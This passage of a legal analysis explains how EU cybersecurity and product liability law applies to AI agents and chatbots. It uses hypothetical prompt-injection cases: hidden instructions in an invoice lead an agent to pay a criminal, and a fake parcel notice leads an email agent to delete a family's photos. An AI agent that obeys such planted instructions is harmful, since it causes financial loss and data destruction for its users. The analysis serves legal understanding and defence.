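Before selling the product, the manufacturer must check that it meets the requirements, which for most software it can do itself. It compiles the technical documentation, including test reports, then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which for software can appear on a website. The invoice agent does not match any of the categories that require a stricter assessment, so it would probably follow this route, and no outsider would review its defences before sale.

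The stricter categories cover "important" products, which the Act divides into two classes. Class I includes browsers and "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". A manufacturer may assess a class I product alone only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has formally recognised) or certain equivalent specifications or certification schemes. Otherwise, it must have a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a member state) either examine the product's design or audit the manufacturer's quality system.

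No such standard was available when the guidance came out, although several drafts were mature, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). If the standards and their alternatives are still missing in December 2027, every new class I product will need an outside assessment.

Classification depends on a product's core functionality. A browser with a built-in AI assistant that reads pages and acts on them is still mainly a browser, so it falls into class I. An agent does not become an important product just because it contains a small browser for looking up suppliers. A voice assistant that controls a home's lights and locks fits the smart home category, but one that takes dictation on an office laptop probably does not. The Act left the technical descriptions of these categories to a separate Commission measure, so the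 category names alone are not enough to settle borderline cases.

Even in class I, the manufacturer might be the only one to examine the AI. Orrick reports that if a harmonised standard covers only a product's core functionality, the manufacturer may assess the whole product itself. It must apply the standard to the core and take its own measures against the risks of the other functions. If a future browser standard did not cover assistants, the manufacturer of an AI browser could apply the standard to the browsing functions and assess for itself how well the assistant resists prompt injection. The manufacturer of an open-source browser can assess it without a notified body regardless of the standard, if it publishes the technical documentation.

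### Support period and updates

The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter, and customers must be able to see the end date when they buy. This could be difficult for a company that rents its model from another developer. If the developer withdrew the model two years into a five-year support period, the manufacturer would have to find a replacement and support the product for three more years.

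The manufacturer must release security updates without delay and free of charge. Where technically feasible, it must also supply them separately from new features, so that customers can get a fix without accepting a redesigned product. A new filter or a tighter permission is easy to release separately. A fix made by retraining is harder to separate from other changes, because a model trained to resist planted instructions may also answer unrelated questions differently.

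The Act lets a manufacturer issue security updates only for the newest version of its software if users of older versions can switch for free and without paying to adapt their equipment. The preamble gives the example of an operating system upgrade that does not need a faster processor. This condition could be expensive for the manufacturer of an agent whose model runs on the customer's own laptop. If the safer new model needs more memory than older laptops have, the manufacturer must keep issuing security updates for the old one.

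The manufacturer must also test the product regularly. According to Orrick, repeating the same tests is not enough under the final guidance, and the manufacturer must review whether new threats call for new tests. This is particularly important for language models, because a model can learn to reject a fixed set of planted messages and still obey one that is worded differently.

### When a new model makes a new product

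An update is a substantial modification if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's purpose, and the updated product then needs a new conformity assessment. According to Orrick's summary of the final guidance on software updates, a significant change in the product's cybersecurity risks also counts as a substantial modification. The definition does not mention models, so manufacturers have to apply the general test to them.

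Retraining that only makes the model harder to manipulate should not count as a substantial modification. Minor fine-tuning should not count either, as long as tests show no loss of security.

Replacing the model is harder to judge. The purpose stays the same, but the new model may be more resistant to familiar attacks and vulnerable to others that the old one resisted. The assessment depends largely on where the manufacturer has put the product's defences. If the approval step and the spending limit are in ordinary code outside the model, they work as before, and the manufacturer has a good argument that the replacement is not substantial. If the agent relies mainly on the model's ability to recognise malicious text, a new model also changes the product's main security measure. The CRA thus gives manufacturers a reason to build safeguards outside the model.

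It is unclear whether a developer's update to a rented model counts as a change to the invoice agent that uses it, because the remote model is not legally part of the product. The manufacturer must keep its risk assessment up to date either way, so it would be wise to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes.

A substantial modification has milder consequences than companies had feared. The manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification did not affect, and according to Orrick, it must reconsider the support period but need not restart it. The Cybersecurity Coalition had worried that every bug fix might trigger another five years of support, and it welcomed the Commission's clarification that minor updates do not automatically do so.

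A product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 must meet the Act's main requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, and even then only the modified part must comply. All downloads of a software version count as placed on the market on the day the manufacturer first offered it. A version released in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Annex I, though few AI agents are likely to remain unchanged for that long.

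### Which AI incidents a manufacturer must report

Manufacturers must already report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, including for products that were on the market before this duty began. They report through a single online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
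|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer, after a prompt initial assessment, is reasonably certain that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has compromised the product. The new reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so cyberresilienceact.eu advises companies to rely on their own records as evidence.

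If a criminal sends an invoice with hidden instructions and the agent pays it, the manufacturer must report the attack. The reporting duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission, which the email and payment record could supply. The final report is due after a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, so the duty also covers a weakness that the manufacturer can reduce but not remove.

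It is less clear whether a manufacturer must report again when another criminal succeeds with different wording, because the duty applies to vulnerabilities rather than individual attacks. A manufacturer that classed all prompt injection as one vulnerability might claim that a single report covered all later attacks of that kind. Requiring a report for each new way of getting past the product's defences would be more sensible, since the authorities could otherwise learn nothing after the first case.

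A researcher who demonstrates the attack on their own laptop does not trigger the duty, because the owner agreed and nobody acted maliciously. But the manufacturer now knows about the vulnerability and has to deal with it. Jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into breaking its developer's rules, will also usually fall outside the duty. Users who jailbreak an agent on their own computers have the owner's permission. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could say it never gave permission, but a forbidden answer does not in itself compromise anyone's data or systems.

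An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code into the product or the user's systems. In the early warning, the manufacturer must state whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, which implies that accidents with no attacker involved can also be reportable.

Suppose the invoice agent misunderstands a request and deletes a year of accounts. The agent used a permission that the customer had given it, and no security measure failed, though one could argue that it failed to protect important data. The Commission's draft refers to incidents that have led to "the security of its product being compromised", which suggests that an ordinary mistake would not count. A manufacturer that is unsure can report voluntarily, and under the Act, reporting alone does not increase its liability.

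### Harm without an attacker

The CRA mostly does not cover harm that an AI product causes when nobody has attacked it. If the invoice agent gives wrong tax advice or insults a supplier, it may be a bad or even dangerous product, but it is not insecure. The preamble leaves such risks to other EU safety laws. Where none of those laws applies, it refers to the General Product Safety Regulation, which protects consumers and so would do little for a business that had bought the agent.

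The Act's security requirements can also cover failures that involve no attack. Annex I requires products to minimise their own negative impact on the services of other devices and networks, so an agent that got stuck in a loop and overwhelmed a supplier's website with requests might breach this requirement. Some security measures also prevent ordinary mistakes. For example, a person who must approve each payment may catch a misread invoice as well as a malicious one.

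### Fines

A manufacturer that breaches the Annex I requirements or its main duties, including reporting, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €250 million. Giving an authority misleading information carries a fine of up to €5 million or 1% of turnover. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a product, including a compliant product that presents a significant cybersecurity risk to health, safety or certain other public interests. A breach can help an injured person prove a defect under the PLD.

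Micro and small enterprises cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, though they can be fined for missing the later ones. The reporting duty began in September 2026, but the article on fines does not apply until 11 December 2027. For the first fifteen months, a manufacturer that fails to report therefore breaks the law without risking the Act's own fines.

### How compliance counts under the AI Act

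Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The invoice agent is probably not a high-risk system, but a version that ranked job applicants would be, and its manufacturer would have to comply with both laws. Under Article 12 of the CRA, such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the product and the manufacturer's processes satisfy Annex I and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The manufacturer must still prove accuracy and robustness.

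A standard CRA risk assessment may therefore not be enough. Under the preamble, the assessment for a high-risk system should cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. It must also cover risks to fundamental rights where relevant.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the list of vulnerabilities in Article 15 of the AI Act does not suit agents well, though it accepts that the article's general wording covers many kinds of manipulation. It also accepts that the Act's duty to assess foreseeable misuse partly makes up for the list's limits. The CRA may also help, because Annex I covers access controls, attack surfaces and limiting damage. These matter a great deal for an agent because they affect what an attacker can do after fooling the model.

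If a product falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies. However, the CRA's procedure applies to the cybersecurity of important products that would need a notified body under the CRA but could be self-assessed under the AI Act. The manufacturer of an AI browser therefore could not avoid an outside security assessment by selling it as a high-risk system.

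The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, copied the rule on deemed compliance into the AI Act as Article 42(3). According to its preamble, this was meant to make the link between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act more visible without changing it.

The regulation's larger effect was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028. The CRA's main duties begin nine days after the earlier date, so a manufacturer that wants to rely on a CRA declaration for a recruitment agent will need to prepare it before the CRA requires one. Systems already on the market before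 the relevant date generally do not have to meet the new duties unless their design changes significantly.

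## When an AI model is a product under EU liability law, and who answers for it

The EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD) covers more AI products than the CRA because it applies regardless of how the software reaches the user. Article 4 lists software as a product, alongside movable goods, electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files, such as designs for a 3D printer. According to the preamble, this includes cloud software and AI systems, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

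A chatbot that people use only in a browser is therefore a product under the PLD, although the Commission reads the CRA as excluding it. The PLD exists to compensate people for harm, and the harm is the same wherever the model runs. A free chatbot is also a product if a company supplies it in the course of business.

The chatbot's provider would have a weak case for arguing that it sells a service rather than a product. The preamble also excludes "services as such", but it explicitly includes software-as-a-service. The preamble does not bind courts as the articles do, but judges use it to interpret them, and nothing in Article 4 contradicts it. Germany's bill took the same view of cloud software, according to slides from the medical technology association BVMed (2026).

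A bare file of model weights is a harder case, as it is under the CRA. The preamble excludes the content of digital files and the "mere source code" of software, and a developer could argue that weights resemble either one. But the directive defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that forms part of a product or connects to it. Once a company builds the weights into an app, they fit that definition whether or not they are computer code.

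### Krone and the information exclusion

The preamble also excludes information, probably because of a 2021 judgment about a newspaper column. In 2016, the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung printed a herbalist priest's advice to treat rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ* recounts that the column mistakenly told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and that a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The reader sued the publisher, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product.

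Harmful advice printed in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). The case note *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered* explains that the 1985 directive applied to movable goods and not to services. The Court regarded the advice as a service and the printed newspaper as only its medium. The barristers' note *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2TG, 2021) reports that judges must assess a defect by characteristics inherent to the product, which the advice was not. The commentary *Product Liability for Information products?* accepts the result but not all of the Court's arguments.

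### When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice

Suppose a chatbot gives the same advice, and a user leaves the horseradish on for three hours.

The provider would argue that information caused the injury. The words are the same as the newspaper's, and they did no harm until the user chose to follow them. Under the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution", but here the software ran normally. The legislators wrote the information exclusion after Krone and wanted the directive to reflect recent judgments, so they presumably meant to preserve Krone's result. If wrong content made software defective, companies that run search engines and online encyclopedias might also become strictly liable for errors that readers act on.

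The user would reply that the claim concerns the system that wrote the answer. In Krone, the paper and ink had no influence on the columnist's advice, but a chatbot generates its advice, and its training, instructions and filters affect how often that advice is dangerous. Those are characteristics inherent to the product, as the Court required. The preamble also supports the user, because it says that a company that builds a product that can behave in unforeseen ways remains liable for the resulting harm.

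The directive also covers products whose only output is information. Live traffic data counts as part of a navigation system, and a smoke alarm can be defective because it fails to warn anyone. The directive does not distinguish between devices that report physical conditions and a chatbot that writes prose.

The user has the better argument if the claim is based on a fault in the system, such as a missing check on medical answers, especially if the provider marketed the chatbot for health questions. The argument is weaker if a general chatbot finds the newspaper column online and quotes it accurately, because the newspaper made the error and the chatbot is closer to a medium. No court has yet applied the new directive, so neither side can be confident. A user who wins this argument must still prove a defect.

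The dispute mostly does not arise with AI agents. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the software causes the damage directly, without anyone having to read or believe its output.

### Who is liable when several companies build the product

An American developer trains a model, and a German reseller brings it onto the EU market. A Dutch company fine-tunes the model to plan exercise programmes. A French company builds the result into a paid app that sets the resistance on gym machines. At a gym in Lyon, the app sets one machine far too heavy, and a member tears a shoulder muscle. Depending on where the defect lies, the member may be able to sue the developer, the reseller, the fine-tuning company or the app maker, but not the gym, without proving fault.

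The French company is the app's manufacturer. It would be the manufacturer even if it had only put its name on an app someone else wrote, because the directive treats anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer as one. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. The French company is also liable for defective components, including the model, if it built them into the app or agreed to let someone else do so.

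The American developer made a component, so the member can sue it directly if the model was defective and made the app defective. The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect resulted from the app's design or the app maker's instructions, for example by showing that the app passed the model's numbers to the machine without checking them against a safe maximum. Under the CRA, by contrast, a developer may owe no duties for a model that another company's app calls remotely.

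The developer's position is much the same if the app reaches the model over the internet. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions and the service is within the product manufacturer's control. It calls this a related service, and the preamble's examples include a voice assistant that operates other products. Internet access is not a related service, but a product that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection can be defective.

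Control can depend on whether the manufacturer consented to the connection. A manufacturer consents if it presents another company's service as part of its product, but not if it only makes a connection technically possible or recommends certain brands. If a coding agent comes with a rival's model as the default, the agent's maker has very likely consented. It is less clear whether the maker consents by offering a menu of supported models. If the user enters the address of a model that the maker has never heard of, the maker has not consented, and a user harmed by a defect in that model must seek compensation from the model's developer.

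The Dutch company becomes a manufacturer if its fine-tuning substantially modified the model outside the original developer's control and it then supplied the result. Where product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, as the CRA arguably does for the products it covers, the directive uses that threshold. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Training a general model to set loads on gym machines would probably meet both conditions, but training it to write in a friendlier tone would probably meet neither.

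The Dutch company can still avoid liability as a modifier by proving that the defect lies in a part its modification did not affect. This is much harder to prove for a fine-tuned model than for a drill with a replaced handle, because fine-tuning can change behaviour in areas that the training examples did not cover.

A developer that lets customers upload examples and fine-tune a model on the developer's own computers has authorised the modification, which puts it within the developer's control. If the modification is substantial and makes the model defective, the developer cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after release. A permissive licence for downloadable weights also authorises modifications, so on a literal reading the developer might be liable for changes made by strangers. A court would more likely require consent to a particular modification, but the directive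 does not settle the point.

The German reseller is liable as an importer because it placed a product from outside the EU on the EU market. If the American developer had appointed an authorised representative in the EU, the member could sue the representative too. These rules are meant to give victims a defendant in Europe, but they suit physical goods better than software. A developer that sells subscriptions through its own website may have no importer. The next possible defendant is a fulfilment service provider, but a chatbot doesn't have one, because such a provider must offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching.

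If the victim cannot identify any of these defendants in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one of them or its own supplier within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace, such as an app store, if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace or a trader under its control provided the app.

The gym only used the app, so the directive does not make it liable. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives a similar example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser does not become a manufacturer but remains responsible for mistakes in the letters under the existing rules. The gym could also be liable under national law for its own carelessness, for instance by ignoring earlier complaints about the app. If the gym offered the app under its own name, it would become a manufacturer.

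### Joint liability and recourse

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them. If the gym member loses €60,000 and the French app maker is bankrupt, the member can collect the full sum from the American developer, provided the model itself was defective. A company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. Their contracts may affect how they divide the cost, but not how much the member can claim. Large model developers are likely to be attractive defendants, since they often have more money than the companies that build on their models.

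A manufacturer that pays compensation for a defective software component in its product cannot reclaim the money from the component's supplier if the supplier is a small company and the manufacturer has waived that right by contract. This rule could help the Dutch fine-tuner, but not a leading model developer. A small laboratory might not qualify either if it belongs to a large group, because the directive counts partner and linked companies when measuring size. The law firm Covington reported in June 2026 that the German and Slovak drafts left the rule out. The German government thought the rule unnecessary because of existing German contract law.

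### Free open-weight models in paid apps

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the original developer, is liable for the software's defects.

Suppose a university publishes a model under a permissive licence and takes neither money nor personal data in return. A company builds the model into a paid app that checks whether medicines are safe to combine. If a defect in the model injures a user, the app maker is liable and the university is not. The app maker has no right under the directive to recover any compensation it pays from the university.

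The result may be different if a large AI company publishes the model. A company can act commercially without charging, and the preamble gives the example of products supplied in a sponsoring campaign. A free model that advertises the company's paid cloud service looks similar. Januschewsky tentatively treats free tools on a company's website as commercial, reasoning that the business context matters more than the price. The AI company could reply that the preamble's passage on open-source software mentions only software supplied in exchange for a price or personal data, and that downloading the model requires neither. If a court rejected that argument, the AI company would be liable alongside the app maker for a defective model.

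The preamble describes open-source software in much the same terms as the CRA. A restrictive licence therefore rules out the exclusion and, as under the CRA, it is unsettled what counts as a model's source code. If the exclusion does not apply, a company that releases the model in the course of business can be liable for defects even if it earned nothing from the release.

### Which version of an updated model the new rules cover

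The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive continues to apply only to products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered products placed on the market that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

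Developers repeatedly change the model behind a chatbot after it enters the market. After a substantial modification, the directive treats the result as a new product supplied on the date of the change. This includes substantial changes that happen because an AI system continues to learn. Smaller updates do not restart the ten-year period after which claims expire, which suggests that they do not bring an old product under the new rules either. The table applies these rules to a hypothetical chatbot.

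| Event | Rules that probably apply |
|---|---|
| A company launches a chatbot in October 2026 | 1985 directive |
| It adds a safety filter in January 2027 | 1985 directive |
| It installs a new model in March 2027 that adds unforeseen abilities and new hazards | New directive |
| It launches a separate chatbot in April 2027 | New directive |

The manufacturer's initial risk assessment could affect whether an upgraded model is treated as a new product. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change in performance counts as a substantial modification only if that assessment did not foresee it. A developer that predicted regular model upgrades in 2026 could argue that a far more capable model in 2027 is still the old product. A court might reject a prediction vague enough to cover any upgrade, but the rule's wording gives developers an incentive to write one.

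It is also unclear which rules apply when someone subscribes in 2027 to a version that the developer launched in November 2026. The developer would argue that it placed that version on the market at launch, before the deadline. The Commission takes this view of software downloads under the CRA, but the PLD does not address the question. If the old rules apply, the victim may first have to argue that software is a product. Victims will therefore need to know which version they used and when the developer released it, and often only the developer will have those records.

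### Which countries have adopted the directive

By early December 2026, at least four member states had adopted laws implementing the directive. Hungary's parliament acted first, in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. Before Germany's vote, Reed Smith had counted eleven other countries with draft laws, seven more at an earlier stage, and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Portugal. Austria has since published a draft, but Januschewsky found no government bill before its parliament as of 4 December. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although it is outside the EU.

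An injured person cannot normally rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it, so in a country that misses the deadline, someone harmed by a chatbot will have to sue under the existing law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to read a statute about movable goods as covering a chatbot.

The directive generally forbids member states from making its rules stricter or looser. Even so, Reed Smith and Covington found differences between the national texts, most of which were still drafts. The effects on AI claims listed in the table are inferences.

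| Country | Difference | Possible effect on AI claims |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | No defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time | Developers cannot rely on the limits of scientific knowledge about models |
| Finland and Sweden | Less demanding wording on when a court may presume a defect or causation | Victims may find it easier to get help with proof |
| Denmark | Distributors are liable unless they prove that they were not at fault | Resellers may be easier to sue |
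| Denmark | Courts may order a company to compile new documents from existing information | Victims may get a usable account of how a developer tested its model |
| Netherlands | No express requirement that psychological harm be medically recognised | Users may find it easier to claim for psychological harm from a chatbot |

The directive expressly allows Finland's position on undiscoverable defects. It does not expressly allow the lower threshold in the Finnish and Swedish proposals. Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether that threshold is lawful.

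## How a claimant proves that an AI system was defective under EU law

A customer installs an app whose AI agent reads their email and tidies their cloud storage. The developer trained the agent's model, runs it on its own servers and launched the app in February 2027. In May, the customer receives a message that looks like a parcel notice but contains hidden instructions for any AI assistant to empty the photo folder and then the recycle bin. The agent follows this prompt injection and deletes eleven years of family photographs, for which the family has no backup.

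The European Union's Product Liability Directive (PLD), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers the loss because nobody used the photographs for work. Article 10 requires the customer to prove that the agent was defective, that the damage occurred and that the defect caused it. National law sets the standard of proof, which according to the preamble is often a high degree of probability.

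The developer might first argue that it sold an email service, not a product. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), by the European Law Institute, a non-profit that recommends legal reforms, proposes treating software as a product when the customer uses it under their own authority, as someone driving their own car does and a taxi passenger does not. The relevant factors are who chose the software, who decides when it runs, who supplies the input and who checks the output. These factors are hard to apply to an email agent because it runs unattended and strangers write much of what it reads. But the customer chose it and gave it access to the account, so it is probably a product.

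### The test for a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The preamble explains that these expectations are those of the public at large, so it doesn't matter whether a particular customer was unusually trusting or wary. The test concerns safety, not fitness for use, so an agent that files newsletters in the wrong folder is not defective for that reason alone.

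A court must consider all the circumstances. Article 7 lists nine, and the right-hand column below applies them to the email agent.

| Circumstance | Possible bearing on the email agent |
|---|---|
| Presentation, design and instructions | An advert promising that users can forget about their inbox raises expectations |
| Reasonably foreseeable use | Many users will leave the agent running and never read its activity list |
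| Ability to keep learning or gain new features | The agent may store a planted instruction as a "memory" and act on it later |
| Effect of other products used with it | The storage service may let any connected program empty the recycle bin |
| When the product left the manufacturer's control | The developer still controls the model and can change it |
| Safety requirements, including cybersecurity | The CRA's security requirements, once they apply |
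| Recalls and other safety interventions | The developer may have switched off the deletion tool after complaints |
| Needs of the intended users | A version for older people may need clearer warnings before it acts |
| Failure of a product meant to prevent damage | This would matter if the company had sold the agent as a filter for malicious email |

Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The preamble gives the examples of a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A customer who approves an agent's twentieth request of the day without reading it is behaving much like that operator, so a developer should not assume that an approval button always makes an agent safe.

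The rule on timing also favours the customer. For an ordinary product, the court considers the safety people could expect when the manufacturer released it. If the manufacturer keeps control after release, for example because it can still supply updates, the court considers the safety people could expect when that control ends. The developer of the email agent therefore cannot rely on the state of security in February if attackers had become more skilled by May. If a model becomes defective by learning after release, the European Law Institute expects the manufacturer to remain liable in most cases, since the defect will typically result from the design.

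### What safety people may expect from a system that makes mistakes

The developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent to be right every time, because users know that language models make mistakes and most providers display a reminder near the text box. On this argument, the public accepts a single mistake, however harmful.

People are entitled to expect a product to be safe even if they know it can fail. Drivers know that brakes sometimes fail, for example, but they are still entitled to brakes that work. The court will consider a printed reminder because it is part of the product's presentation. According to the directive's preamble, however, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The preamble also says that people can legitimately expect software and its algorithms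 to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour.

The developer could add that no one knows how to make a model immune to planted instructions. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, recalls the view of Hans Claudius Taschner, who helped draft the 1985 directive, that a manufacturer that cannot make a product sufficiently safe should not sell it. Applied strictly, this view would keep most agents off the market. A court could avoid that result by considering the whole product and not only the model. Even if the public must accept that a model will sometimes misread a message, it can still expect the product to prevent a stranger's message from permanently erasing a customer's files.

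The preamble supports higher expectations for riskier products and gives life-sustaining medical devices as its example. By the same reasoning, people may expect more of an agent that can delete files or spend money than of one that only drafts replies.

Harm from a wrong answer is harder to fit into the test. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, gives the example of diagnostic software that fails to detect a lesion. Bertolini thinks that such software may perform badly without being unsafe, and that a court would have to stretch the concept of a defect to cover it. The example may be easier than Bertolini suggests. Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed in that purpose, and software that looks for cancer resembles a smoke alarm. A patient who relied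 on a general chatbot would still face Bertolini's objection, because a general chatbot is not meant to prevent damage.

### One bad output, a failure rate or a missing safeguard

The customer must also identify the defect, which could be the deletion itself, the agent's tendency to follow planted instructions, or the lack of a safeguard against permanent deletion.

Lawyers distinguish manufacturing defects, where one item departs from a sound design, from design defects, which every item shares. Rimkutė notes that people can expect products to conform almost fully to a safe design, so a departure that affects safety will usually prove a manufacturing defect. A cracked glass bottle is the standard example. But the customer's agent ran the same model as everyone else's, and any copy might have followed the parcel notice. The deletion is therefore evidence of a possible design defect, not a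 manufacturing defect in itself. It would be different if a faulty update had damaged this customer's installation.

A claimant may be able to use a product's failure rate to prove a defect. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from product groups with a far higher failure rate than normal. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, the Court allowed judges to treat such a device as defective without proof that the one inside the patient was faulty. The preamble to the new directive adopts this idea for products from the same series as one already proven defective. This idea suits AI well because every user of a model version relies on the same weights. If one claimant proves that a version was defective, later claimants could cite that finding.

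The customer still needs a benchmark to judge a failure rate against. Patients could compare pacemakers with other pacemakers, but there is no settled rate at which a normal email agent follows planted instructions, and the measured rate depends on how hard testers try to make it fail. The customer also cannot win merely by showing that a rival's agent performs better in tests, because the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

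A failure rate can also leave it unclear whether the defect caused a particular loss. Suppose that acceptably safe agents obey 1% of planted messages and this one obeys 3%. If the defect is the excess over 1%, about two-thirds of the agent's failures would not have happened with an acceptable product, so the defect probably caused any particular loss. If the agent instead obeys 1.5%, only a third of its failures come from the excess, and the customer may lose the case even though the agent is less safe than it should be.

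The customer's simplest argument is that the agent lacked a safeguard against permanently deleting files without asking. The developer could have required approval, kept deleted files for thirty days or blocked deletions while the agent was reading mail from unknown senders. The customer can make this argument to a judge without explaining how the model works. Rimkutė reads the directive as allowing evidence of a safer design to support a claim, but not to decide the case by itself. If the developer added an approval step a week after the deletion, that would not prove on its own that the earlier version was defective.

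### How disclosure works

The customer has the parcel notice and perhaps the storage company's record of the deletion, but the developer has nearly all the other evidence. Article 9 lets the customer obtain evidence from the developer.

1. The customer sues. Article 9 applies only within a lawsuit, though it leaves national rules on earlier disclosure in place.
2. The customer presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The hidden text in the parcel notice and a record showing that the agent emptied the folder minutes later should be enough.
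3. The customer asks for relevant evidence that the developer has at its disposal. According to the preamble, this can include new documents that the developer must compile from existing material.
4. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, weighing the interests of everyone concerned, including the protection of trade secrets.
5. The court may require the developer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate.

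In this case, the most useful evidence would be the record of the session, which should show the text the model received, the model version, the command the agent issued and any filter that failed to stop it. The customer could also ask for the agent's standing instructions, its permissions and the results of tests with planted messages before release. Earlier complaints about similar deletions would help, as would internal documents explaining why the developer rejected an approval step. A list of successful test attacks might show that the developer knew the agent could erase files on a stranger's instructions.

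The model's weights would probably not help. Analyzing them would take a team of specialists and might not reveal why the model acted on this message. A court could reasonably refuse to order their disclosure when the test results provide the same information with less work.

The developer will say that its filters and standing instructions are trade secrets, and that publishing its test attacks would help criminals. The court can order disclosure but limit it by restricting the documents to a few people, holding part of the hearing in private or releasing a redacted version. For example, it might let the customer's expert read the test attacks in full but give only their number and success rate in the public judgment.

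The developer can also request evidence if it shows that it needs it to defend itself. It might ask for the customer's settings, the original email with its technical headers and proof that no family member deleted the photographs. A customer who cleans up the mailbox after the attack could destroy the best evidence in the case.

The directive does not harmonise the rules on disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. If the app maker rented its model from another company, its records might contain only the request and the response, while the model's developer held the test results. The customer could try to get those results by also suing the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. Article 9's disclosure rules would then apply to both companies.

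Disclosure also helps only if the evidence still exists. A developer that routinely erases session records after thirty days may have nothing left to disclose by the time the customer finds a lawyer. The customer should write to the developer immediately and ask it to keep the records.

### The presumptions

A presumption requires the court to treat a fact as proven unless the other side disproves it. Rimkutė explains that a judge who is still in doubt at the end of the case must decide that point against the developer. Article 10 contains five presumptions, and the developer can rebut all of them.

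| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | How the developer could answer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | It never had the evidence, or the agent was safe regardless |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | It met the rule, or the rule protects against something else |
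| An obvious malfunction causes the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect | The agent worked as designed |
| A defect is established and the damage is typical of it | Causal link | Something else deleted the photographs |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The evidence is clear enough to apply the normal standard of proof |

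If a developer fails to disclose evidence that a court ordered under Article 9, the court presumes that the product was defective, which gives developers a reason to comply. A developer that withheld the session record would have to prove that the agent was safe, probably without using that record. The presumption covers only the defect, so the customer must still connect the defect to the deletion.

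The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. Rimkutė gives the example of an autonomous cleaning robot that suddenly accelerates into its owner, and argues that the victim would not have to find the fault in its control software. A Green member made a similar point in October's parliamentary debate on AI liability, saying "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," according to Stanciuc.

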